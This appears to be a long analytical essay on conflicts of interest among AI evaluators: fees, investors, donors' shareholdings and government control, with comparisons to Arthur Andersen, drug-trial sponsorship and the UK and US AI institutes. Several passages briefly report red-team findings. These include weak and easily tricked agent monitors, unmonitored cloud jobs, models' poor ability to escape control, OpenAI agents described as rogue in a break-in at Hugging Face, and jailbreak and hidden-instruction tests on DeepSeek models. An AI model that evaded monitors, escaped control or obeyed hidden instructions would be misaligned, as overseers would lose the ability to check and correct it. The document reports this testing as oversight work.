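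Hobbhahn points out that the IT security market is about 5–10% of the size of the IT market, and thinks AI safety could plausibly reach a similar share of a much larger AI economy. Customers would also give a monitoring company evidence of how agents fail in thousands of real projects, which a research group would struggle to observe. As AI systems become able to do more of the safety work, that work needs more computing power. Hobbhahn expected an organisation could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. Donors might provide such sums, but venture capitalists tend to move faster.

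The plan assumes that what a company learns from today's paying customers will also apply to more dangerous future systems. Hobbhahn calls this assumption "load-bearing" and accepts that the plan is a bad idea if the assumption is wrong. Theoretical research and most work on AI governance would still belong in nonprofits, because they have no business case.

Hobbhahn gives the best objections in the same essay. Hobbhahn worries about a company "getting pulled sideways". It might start by selling safety evaluations to developers, then find that they will pay more for capability tests and training environments. Or it might find that developers are too small a market and end up serving ordinary businesses, whose problems have little to do with extreme risks. Hobbhahn also admits to a personal worry about motivated reasoning, since someone can defend almost any decision that trades safety for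 profit by arguing that the money will help safety later. One reader disagreed in a reply, with reasoning quite close to the kind Hobbhahn fears. Successful startups usually change direction at least once, the reader wrote, so a founder should first build whatever sells and return to safety with more capital.

Hobbhahn's argument is stronger for products than for published findings. A bank that buys monitoring software loses money if the software misses a rogue agent, so the market rewards accuracy, at least for failures the bank can notice. A developer that commissions a public evaluation, however, may benefit from mild findings. Apollo does both kinds of work, and success in selling products would not be evidence that its incentives are sound when it publishes evaluations.

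### Who gets paid

OpenAI says it offers to pay outside assessors because they need stable funding, and each can accept or decline "depending on their organizational philosophy". Its November 2025 policy does not name those that accept.

Under OpenAI's sample contracts, an evaluator may reuse its work from the engagement for research, publication or teaching, with OpenAI's approval, but not commercially. This affects companies more than charities, because a company that designs a new test during the engagement cannot sell it to its next customer and so depends more on the fee. Individual contracts may differ from the sample.

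On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators that would work inside the company: two charities, METR and Transluce, and two companies, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that during the six-week pilot, OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace, but neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment. METR also declines cash. What Apollo Research and Goodfire earn is less clear. At Anthropic, the company Accenture takes a fee, while the charity METR does not.

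A developer can present paid and unpaid evaluators side by side, and readers can't tell which were paid unless someone discloses it. Evaluators could easily state their fee in each report, even if only as a range.

### Goodfire, its investor and its customer

In April 2025, Anthropic joined a $50 million funding round for Goodfire, which sells tools for studying models' internal workings. Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, led the round. Nineteen months later, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors.

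*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses the case to criticise AEF-1, a set of conditions for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators. AEF-1 rules out control by the company under evaluation but only requires a competitor's stake to be disclosed. In principle, Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI without breaking the rule on control. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the policy of two American heart associations, which lets an expert with ties to a competing drug maker discuss treatment guidelines but not vote on the relevant recommendations. Public announcements show that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, but not whether it still holds the stake or has any control over the company.

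The forum's position has since become stricter, at least for embedded work. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum open letter that more than 100 people signed, calls for evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs, whether or not they are evaluating that company. It also excludes evaluators that have other significant business with frontier companies. A minority stake like Anthropic's in Goodfire would probably meet the ownership condition, unless it gave Anthropic a say in how Goodfire is run.

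Competitor ownership creates a different danger from client payment. An investor in Anthropic gains if OpenAI looks unsafe, and gains even more if OpenAI's technical secrets leak. That could push Goodfire to judge OpenAI harshly, or give OpenAI a reason to restrict what Goodfire sees. Goodfire also has reasons to please OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, as staff tried to understand the security breaches that OpenAI's models had caused. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* says the talks covered a possible acquisition or a partnership. A sale for more than $5 billion would bring in far more money than any plausible testing fee.

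These pressures do not necessarily cancel out. One might affect what Goodfire chooses to publish and the other how hard it looks for faults, and readers cannot measure either effect. There is also some evidence in Goodfire's favour. The company reportedly declined the acquisition because it thought it could do more good, or at least be more valuable, outside OpenAI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

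A bigger concern is that Goodfire may not be evaluating OpenAI at all. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI describes the work as monitoring training runs, finding faults and improving alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz concludes that this looks a lot like contract work, but welcomes it because OpenAI needs the help. That seems right, since the work may make OpenAI's models safer and a rival's minority stake is tolerable in a consultant. But Goodfire's part should not count as a fourth independent opinion on OpenAI's safety.

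### Andersen, Enron and the sale of other services

Financial auditors have long sold other services to the companies they audit. The best-known case is Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, and its client Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in a network of partnerships. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work.

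Some of that other work brought Andersen close to auditing its own advice. A committee of Enron's board found in its *Report of Investigation* (2002) that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on two sets of the partnerships, on top of its normal audit fees. Andersen then audited accounts that depended on those partnerships. In February 2001 its partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and they did. An internal email about the meeting mentioned that fees could reach $100 million a year. The next month, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting expert who had objected to some of Enron's methods, Andersen took him off Enron matters.

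Enron provided well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have done without it, but the partner in charge of the account and the Houston office depended on it. A ban on consulting would not have removed the pressure, since the audit alone brought in $25 million a year. Andersen risked its whole reputation and lost it. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, Andersen had practically ceased to exist.

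Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars auditors of listed companies from selling those clients certain services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations and internal audit work. Auditors can still sell them other services, such as tax advice, if the audit committee of the client's board approves first. They can also still sell consulting to companies they don't audit.

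Meanwhile, the SEC had made companies disclose what they paid their auditors, which allowed researchers to test whether consulting fees buy leniency. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) studied financially distressed companies. An auditor that doubts whether such a company will survive the next year must issue a warning, called a going-concern opinion, which clients hate. If consulting fees bought leniency, auditors with more consulting income should have warned less often about equally troubled clients. The study found no significant relation between these warnings and either consulting fees or total fees. It suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the money.

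*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) found no consistent link between corrections to companies' published accounts and the fees they paid their auditors for designing information systems or for internal audit, two of the services that Congress had just banned. Companies that paid their auditor more for tax advice had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business. Those that paid more for miscellaneous other services had more corrections.

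Other results are less comforting. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies buying relatively more nonaudit services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, a common sign of manipulated earnings. Later researchers disputed the finding. *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (Causholli, Chambers and Payne, 2014) found signs that, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, audits were weaker when the client later bought more of these services. An auditor hoping to win a contract may be easier to influence than one that already has it.

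On balance, selling other services seems to have had little effect on the typical audit opinion. Expecting the same in AI would be risky. The auditors in these studies faced investors who could sue them, and obvious embarrassment if a distressed company went bankrupt a few months after a clean opinion. AI evaluators face few such lawsuits, and most of their mistakes may never come to light. In the inflation model, the profit an evaluator would lose on other sales to a client adds to the fee, while the expected loss of reputation stays the same. Averages can also hide rare disasters, and frontier AI has so few developers that one case like Enron would matter a great deal.

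Accenture is the clearest current example of the overlap. In December 2025, it and Anthropic announced a joint business group and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude. Accenture therefore makes money by helping other companies adopt the models of a developer it evaluates. This work looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the AI Evaluator Forum wants to exclude. Accenture would lose sales if its evaluators found something that made companies hesitate to use Claude.

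The overlap at Apollo is so far mostly a possibility. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the terms restrict whom the team can freely talk to. Its tasks include examining whether training rewards models for subverting human control and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. Apollo and OpenAI have already done joint research on training methods meant to prevent scheming, so Apollo is partly checking an approach it helped test. Apollo also markets a monitoring product called Watcher and has said that its products would go first to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents. If a developer bought Watcher and also hired Apollo to evaluate the developer's monitoring,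 Apollo would be reviewing its own product for a client it wanted to keep.

A rule modeled on Sarbanes-Oxley would let Apollo sell Watcher to banks and software companies but not to developers it evaluates. Apollo would lose some sales, though ordinary businesses are presumably the larger market. Keeping the product team separate from the evaluators is a weaker measure, because both teams report to the same chief executive and earn money for the same shareholders.

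### What the commercial form is good for

Evaluators will have to grow faster than charities can, because Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028 and embedded evaluations occupy several specialists for months at a time. Companies can charge for the work and raise capital to hire people before the fees arrive. An evaluator that refuses developers' money must find a donor for every extra engagement, even when the developer is willing and able to pay.

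Companies can also offer shares, which helps them compete for researchers who could earn far more at a developer than at a charity. But employees who own shares have a personal interest in keeping the largest customers and in any takeover.

One advantage of selling evaluations is that a company can have many clients. Suppose an evaluator gets all its revenue in equal parts from five developers. Losing one would cost it 20% of its revenue, enough to force layoffs. If it instead earned 60% from monitoring software sold to hundreds of other businesses, and the rest equally from the five developers, losing one developer would cost it only 8%. By comparison, many charities get more than 20% of their revenue from a single foundation.

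Five developers are not independent sources of money for an evaluator when all of them dislike a finding. Each would prefer lax standards for the whole industry, so an evaluator known for strict ones could lose several clients at once. Income from outside the industry is better protection, but it raises Hobbhahn's worry about being pulled sideways, because the more an evaluator earns from banks and software companies, the less commercial reason it has to keep testing frontier models at all.

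## Evaluators funded by donations

A charity funded by donations sells nothing to the developer it tests. Its fee *f* in the inflation model for rating agencies is therefore zero, and it gains nothing directly from a false "good" verdict. But it still has to raise next year's budget, and any donor can decline to renew a grant. Donor capture occurs when a funded body's questions or findings shift towards its donors' interests or views.

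Some donors hold shares in AI companies and would lose money if a harsh report lowered the share price. Others believe that AI could be catastrophic and expect the evidence to support that view. A charity with very few donors also has to worry about each donor's preferences, because it might not survive losing one of them as a funder.

### What METR refuses and Transluce accepts

METR's first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding programme housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR also names foundations among its supporters, including Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, as well as individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Longview Philanthropy and the German group Effektiv Spenden support it from pooled funds, which combine many people's gifts and decide where to send them. Public money comes from Britain's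 AI Security Institute and, in small part, from the European AI Office.

In an earlier fundraising post, METR said it was open to gifts from employees of AI companies as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier developers. The words "at the direction of" matter because many wealthy Americans give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The charity legally owns the money, so a rule that covered only employees' own gifts might miss these grants. Gifts from pooled funds are harder to rule out, because if an Anthropic employee gave to a pool and its managers then chose METR, the employee would not have directed the gift.

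Evaluators that refuse this money now give up large sums. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a share-donation programme, in which the company gives up to three shares for each one pledged. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and would draw roughly $53 billion in matches, at $95 a share. METR has about 35 employees, according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). If each cost $400,000 a year, one-thousandth of the combined $76 billion would fund METR for more than five years. METR said in the fundraising post that a lack of money was limiting its hiring to some degree.

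Transluce accepts donations from employees of AI developers and discloses their share of its revenue. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, unrestricted donations from OpenAI employees made up 6% of its revenue in 2025, and those from Anthropic employees made up 32%. The developers themselves gave nothing. Transluce permits itself to do paid evaluations but had not done one by November 3, 2026. When it publishes findings about a model, it discloses whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or the employees of either. It owns no shares in AI developers and bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

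| | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Money from AI companies | Refuses it | May accept it; received none in 2025 |
| Gifts from their current employees | Refuses them | Accepts them; 38% of 2025 revenue |
| Paid evaluations for developers | None | Allowed; none by November 2026 |
| Free model use | Accepts it | May accept it, with disclosure |
| Gifts from former employees and outside investors | Donation rule does not exclude them | May accept them; not part of the 38% |

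The last row shows a weakness in both policies. They depend on where a donor works, but the financial interest comes from owning shares. Someone who left Anthropic last month with $50 million in shares has the same financial interest as before, but METR's rule no longer applies to them. Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave.

Transluce's 32% is a large share, well above the 20% that a company paid equally by five developers would get from each. But the money came from Anthropic employees rather than from Anthropic itself, and employees who give to an outside evaluator presumably want it to look for problems. It also matters a great deal whether the 32% came from one person or from 50 who decide separately. Transluce could settle that by publishing the number of donors and the size of the largest gift.

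METR's refusal leaves readers with less possible bias to assess, but it protects METR only from the influence of the donors it covers. Transluce's disclosure lets readers adjust for possible bias themselves, if they know which way the funding might push the findings. For example, a reader of Transluce's pilot at OpenAI might expect leniency towards OpenAI because of the 6%, or harshness because of the 32% from a rival's staff.

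The percentages may soon rise above Transluce's 2025 figures. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, when the largest gifts will become possible.

### Who owns shares in Anthropic

Critics of the charities worry more about investors than about employees. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the ties between AI companies, wealthy donors, foundations and the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum. According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which set up organisations that present themselves as independent evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had names like "Cleaner Futures". METR judges staff conflicts by whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have materially less trust in the assessment, and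 Bak-Coleman applies the same test to the whole group.

Gyges makes a narrower argument about METR's ties to Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Coefficient gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple invested early in Anthropic. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that METR split off from. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut this tie, but points to $10 million that METR received from a programme that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. METR's list of supporters names neither RAND nor Coefficient, though it ends with "many others".

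It is hard to establish how much of Anthropic the couple's charities own. According to a New York Times report from November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it (quoted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners*). The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

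Bass (2026) claimed on X that the nonprofit is the Good Ventures Foundation, of which Tuna is president, and that the shares are worth more than $7 billion and make up most of its portfolio. The available tax returns can't confirm this because the latest one listed on ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page covers the year ending in June 2024, before the transfer. It shows total assets of $7.94 billion. If the foundation's other assets stayed about the same, a $7 billion holding would be a little under half of the new total. The following year's return would be the first that could show the shares.

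The nonprofit's legal form also affects how much it must pay out. Good Ventures is a private foundation, and American tax law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets a year. A $7 billion stake would require it to pay out roughly $350 million a year, nearly as much as the $377 million it spent on charity in the year to June 2024. Many other kinds of nonprofit have no such requirement. Whichever kind holds the stake, a rise in Anthropic's share price no longer makes the couple richer, but it still increases the money available for grants.

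A similar issue arises with METR's grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's main backer, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Tallinn has described his approach as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. METR's rule allows this money, since Tallinn is not an employee of a frontier developer.

A donor's stake in a developer can be far larger than its grants to an evaluator. If a foundation holds $5 billion in a developer's shares and gives an evaluator $10 million a year, a harsh report that lowers the share price by 1% loses the foundation $50 million, or five years of grants. A 1% fall is small; Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading. This is a real conflict of interest, but a foundation that cared mainly about the share price could easily avoid the loss by not funding evaluators.

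The usual conflict-of-interest rules do not cover shares held by an evaluator's donors. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but an evaluator could meet that condition even if all its donors held shares. Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate or recommend grants to disclose certain close relationships. It defines a conflict as one between an individual's private interests and official responsibilities, which would seem to leave out shares held by a related nonprofit. Bak-Coleman also complains that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard lets donors' stakes go undisclosed. An evaluator could easily fix this by asking each major donor whether it holds shares in a frontier developer and publishing the answers.

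### Donors who think AI is dangerous

As a shareholder, Moskovitz gains from reassuring findings about Anthropic, but worrying findings would better support his public view that AI is moving too fast. On the day of the listing, he said that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing."

Many donors to AI evaluators share this worry. A good number of them come from effective altruism. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the movement as urging people to give where each dollar seems to do the most good. Coefficient's founders sympathised with the movement, and the organisation began funding AI safety about ten years ago, when hardly anyone else did.

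A donor with firm views can influence research without pressuring anyone. Donors pick groups whose plans make sense to them, and researchers apply to groups whose fears they share. A researcher who concluded that the danger was exaggerated might leave the field or never enter it. Even if everyone were honest, the field could spend too much time on rogue AI and too little on, say, privacy or discrimination, and it could read too much into ambiguous results. Selection could also work in the opposite direction if donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic prefer groups that want to improve the company over groups that want to stop it.

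If a donor owns shares in Anthropic and worries about AI risk, these two interests would tend to bias a test of Anthropic in opposite directions. They could well bias a test of OpenAI in the same direction, because an investor in Anthropic may gain when its main rival looks unsafe. OpenAI thus has more reason than Anthropic to worry about charities funded by such donors. Critics mostly complain instead that METR is too close to Anthropic to judge it.

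Bass argues that alarm benefits Anthropic too, because it creates hype and may lead to rules that favour the company. General alarm might have that effect. But a specific finding that Anthropic's own agents can evade its monitoring could make customers hesitate and regulators ask questions, so it is hard to see how the company would benefit from it.

Firm views also helped, because people who held them paid for the expertise before there was a market for it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Coefficient had given Redwood $36.6 million the previous November. Coefficient's chief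 executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He added that government institutes had struggled to keep their staff.

### A small pool of money

METR's *Why donate?* page says that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. Its donors are varied and include Pew and Packard, which are old, general-purpose foundations with no particular attachment to effective altruism. But METR names its donors without saying how much each gives. A charity that gets 10% of its budget from each of ten donors is fairly free to annoy any of them. Its donor list would look the same if one donor provided 91% and the other nine 1% each, but the charity would then depend on that one donor.

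Even a varied list of donors can overstate the number of independent funding decisions. Grantmakers in a small field know each other, and some pass on each other's money, as RAND did with Coefficient's. A group that one grantmaker rejects may find the others cautious. When Open Philanthropy withdrew from some areas, one critic complained that it had also cut off groups associated with certain ideas, however good their other work was. If that complaint was fair, grantees have reason to be careful about what they say, even on subjects far from the grant. The same money also reaches some of the journalists who might report on this. Transformer, which covers AI policy, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

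The pool is likely to grow, mostly with money from AI companies' shares. Smith cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the money. Berger denied that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation" and said it did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between the two companies. That may be true of the people who run it now, but Smith also calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives. A grantmaker hoping for their money would have a new reason to avoid offending them, whatever its founders did with their old shares.

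TNW argues that funding for scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' share prices, so it would shrink just as the need for scrutiny grew. TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and the matches were worth $156 billion at $95 a share. Three trading sessions into its listing, the price was $87.64, and Canelakes put the total at about $144 billion. The $12 billion difference would pay for more than 300 grants the size of Redwood's.

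That comparison may also be reassuring. Evaluators need so little of this money that even a crash would leave plenty, provided donors still wanted to fund them and had sold some of their shares in time. The bigger difficulty is that evaluators can't plan around pledges. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their personal shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but in its stock market filing Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A three-year grant paid in advance protects an evaluator better than a much larger pledge, because a donor who dislikes a finding can't cut the funding until the grant runs out.

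### Findings that developers and donors might dislike

A published finding is informative about bias only if it goes against what a particular donor would want. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. The results were unwelcome to OpenAI, but they are little evidence for or against a bias towards Anthropic, since someone with Anthropic shares might have welcomed them.

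For the Frontier Risk Report, David Rein of METR worked inside Anthropic and looked for ways its models could escape control. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Rein found that the models had very broad permissions, that some cloud jobs ran outside the monitoring and that the monitors were trivial to trick. Both these findings and METR's later doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold are awkward for the company, even though critics say its shares have compromised METR.

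None of this addresses the other suspicion, that METR's donors want to hear that AI is dangerous. Better evidence on that point is that METR publishes results that make AI look weaker or safer. In a randomised trial, it found that experienced open-source programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. Rein found the models comically bad at important parts of an escape, too bad to do meaningful damage for now. METR also estimated that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

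So the published record is evidence against a crude version of either accusation, but it cannot rule out a milder one, because outsiders can't see the tests that METR decided not to run or the projects that a charity never proposed because it thought no donor would pay. The pressure that led METR to leave unflattering claims out of the Frontier Risk Report came from its need for access, not from donors.

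### Research on sponsors and grants in other fields

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine, where drug companies pay for many of the studies of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review (Lundh et al., 2017), pooled earlier papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies more often reported favourable results and more often drew favourable conclusions. Differences in the usual measures of study quality, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, did not explain the gap.

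A company can get this result without faking data, for example by comparing its drug with a low dose of a rival's or by not publishing a disappointing trial. An AI evaluation involves similar choices about which abilities to test, how hard to push the model and what counts as a dangerous score.

The review is a limited guide to donations. The papers it covers compare studies that companies and others chose to fund, so some of the gap may exist because companies pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. More importantly, a drug company is testing its own product, so it resembles a developer that hires Irregular or Accenture more than it resembles the Packard Foundation giving money to METR.

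In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues studied grants from American companies' foundations to nonprofits, and the comments that the companies and nonprofits sent to federal agencies about proposed regulations. Shortly after receiving a grant, a nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same regulations as the company whose foundation had funded it. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. When nonprofits funded by a company's foundation commented on the same regulation as the company, the agency's discussion of the final regulation resembled the company's comments more closely.

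This does not prove that the grants changed anyone's mind. Companies may give to nonprofits that already agree with them, and the money lets those nonprofits say so more often. Either way, the regulator hears what sounds like independent support and may not know about the grant. Bak-Coleman's objection to AI evaluators also applies in both cases, because it concerns whether the public can trust a connected group of organisations to provide oversight.

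The companies in *Hall of Mirrors* gave through foundations they controlled. The nearest equivalent in AI is Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns outright and which held shares worth about $74 billion in late November. Transluce would count a grant from such a fund as developer money, because its policy covers affiliated bodies that a developer's leaders control and gives the OpenAI Foundation as an example. Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn have a looser tie to Anthropic, as investors who do not run the company and who say they want it to be safer. To test whether the looser tie makes a difference, researchers could repeat the paper's comparison for AI, using evaluators' comments on proposed AI laws and those of the developers their donors have invested in. Evaluators would first need to publish how much each donor gave and when.

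## Government evaluators and political direction

If METR loses a donor, it can look for another, but a government evaluator usually has a single funder, which also chooses its head and decides whether it continues to exist. A government evaluator doesn't need fees from developers or gifts from their shareholders, but it is exposed to political direction, meaning that the government of the day influences what it tests, finds or publishes. Ministers may want investment from the companies whose models the evaluator tests, use those models in their own departments, or want their country's companies to beat foreign rivals.

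### What a government controls, and what a law can change

A government can change what the public learns without rewriting any reports, for example by giving the evaluator too little money to run a test or telling it to test something else.

| Power | How a government can use it | What a statute can do |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Starve an inconvenient body, or pay only for work it likes | Authorise money for several years; let the body send its request straight to the legislature |
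| Choice of head | Appoint an ally, dismiss a critic or leave the post empty | Set qualifications, a fixed term and grounds for dismissal |
| Choice of subjects | Order tests of some models and not others | List required subjects; let the body open its own investigations |
| Publication | Delay, edit or classify reports | Set deadlines and limit the grounds for withholding |
| Name and existence | Change the remit, merge the body or close it | Require a vote of the legislature |

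A statute protects an evaluator best against abolition, because a minister cannot repeal an act alone. It gives its budget less protection. American law separates authorising a sum from appropriating it, so an evaluator with an authorised budget of $50 million gets nothing until Congress appropriates the money. A publication rule needs an exception for findings that would help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and the officials who apply the exception usually work for the same government. The law can do very little about a director who avoids subjects that would annoy the minister because he or she wants another term.

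### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million and became the AI Safety Institute that November. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own, so the technology secretary could merge or close it without asking Parliament. In 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its chair was the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

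In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a new team there to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had warned against excessive regulation of AI, and Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the summit's declaration.

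Some critics concluded that the UK government had changed the name to please the US government. The timing fits, but nobody has produced a document that confirms this motive. Whatever the motive, a minister was able to narrow the institute's remit by press release. The change did less damage than people worried about loss of control of AI had feared, since the institute was still testing an Anthropic model for attempts at self-preservation seven months later.

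### CAISI's first new name

The American evaluator also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, under President Biden. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory within the Commerce Department. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. In March *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with partner researchers and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias".

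In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", and complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept its voluntary tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks. Lutnick also told it to examine foreign models for security flaws and foreign influence, and to resist burdensome regulation of American technology abroad, a task more suited to a trade ministry than a testing laboratory.

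CAISI is also very small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At $400,000 a year per employee, that allocation would pay for 25 people.

### The tests of DeepSeek

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, including for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. CAISI published its first such evaluation at the end of September. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks.

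NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get past a model's refusals. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in material an AI agent would read during a task, and one DeepSeek model was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow them. DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

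The evaluation clearly had a political motive. GovCon Exec quotes Lutnick crediting Trump's plan for the evaluation and saying that the results show "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Most of the evidence suggests that this motive did not distort the measurements. CAISI named the models and described its tests, and anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat much of the work. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, based on tests from April 2026, put that model about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a private research group, had estimated that Chinese models had lagged by an average of about seven months since 2023, so CAISI does not seem to have exaggerated the gap in capability.

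The choice of comparisons deserves more criticism. CAISI found that one American model performed comparably to DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average. It therefore can't have been the model that solved 20% more tasks, so a customer can't get both advantages from either model. CAISI also tested for Communist Party narratives but not for official American ones. The software developer Eric Hartford argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that the report presented ordinary weaknesses of open models as a national threat without finding any hidden malicious code. That is a fair complaint about the tone, though a bank choosing a model for its AI agents would still want to know about the hijacking result.

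CAISI has since assessed other Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* described Moonshot AI's model as the most capable from China when it was released in November 2025, but still behind the leading American models. NIST also published a preliminary comparison of its successor, Kimi K3, and warned that the hacking score was less certain than other models' because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. NIST would be unlikely to volunteer this if it only wanted to embarrass China. The political direction is easier to see in the choice of subjects. These reports use American models as the standard for comparison, and readers learn much less about the dangers of those models.

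### CAISI in 2026

The government hired a new director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired that person within days, the Associated Press reported. The firing shows how little protection the post has, but it is very unlikely to have been punishment for a finding, because the director had barely started. The next director, Chris Fall, stepped down after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported in July that Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, would be acting head. Raman still held both jobs in November.

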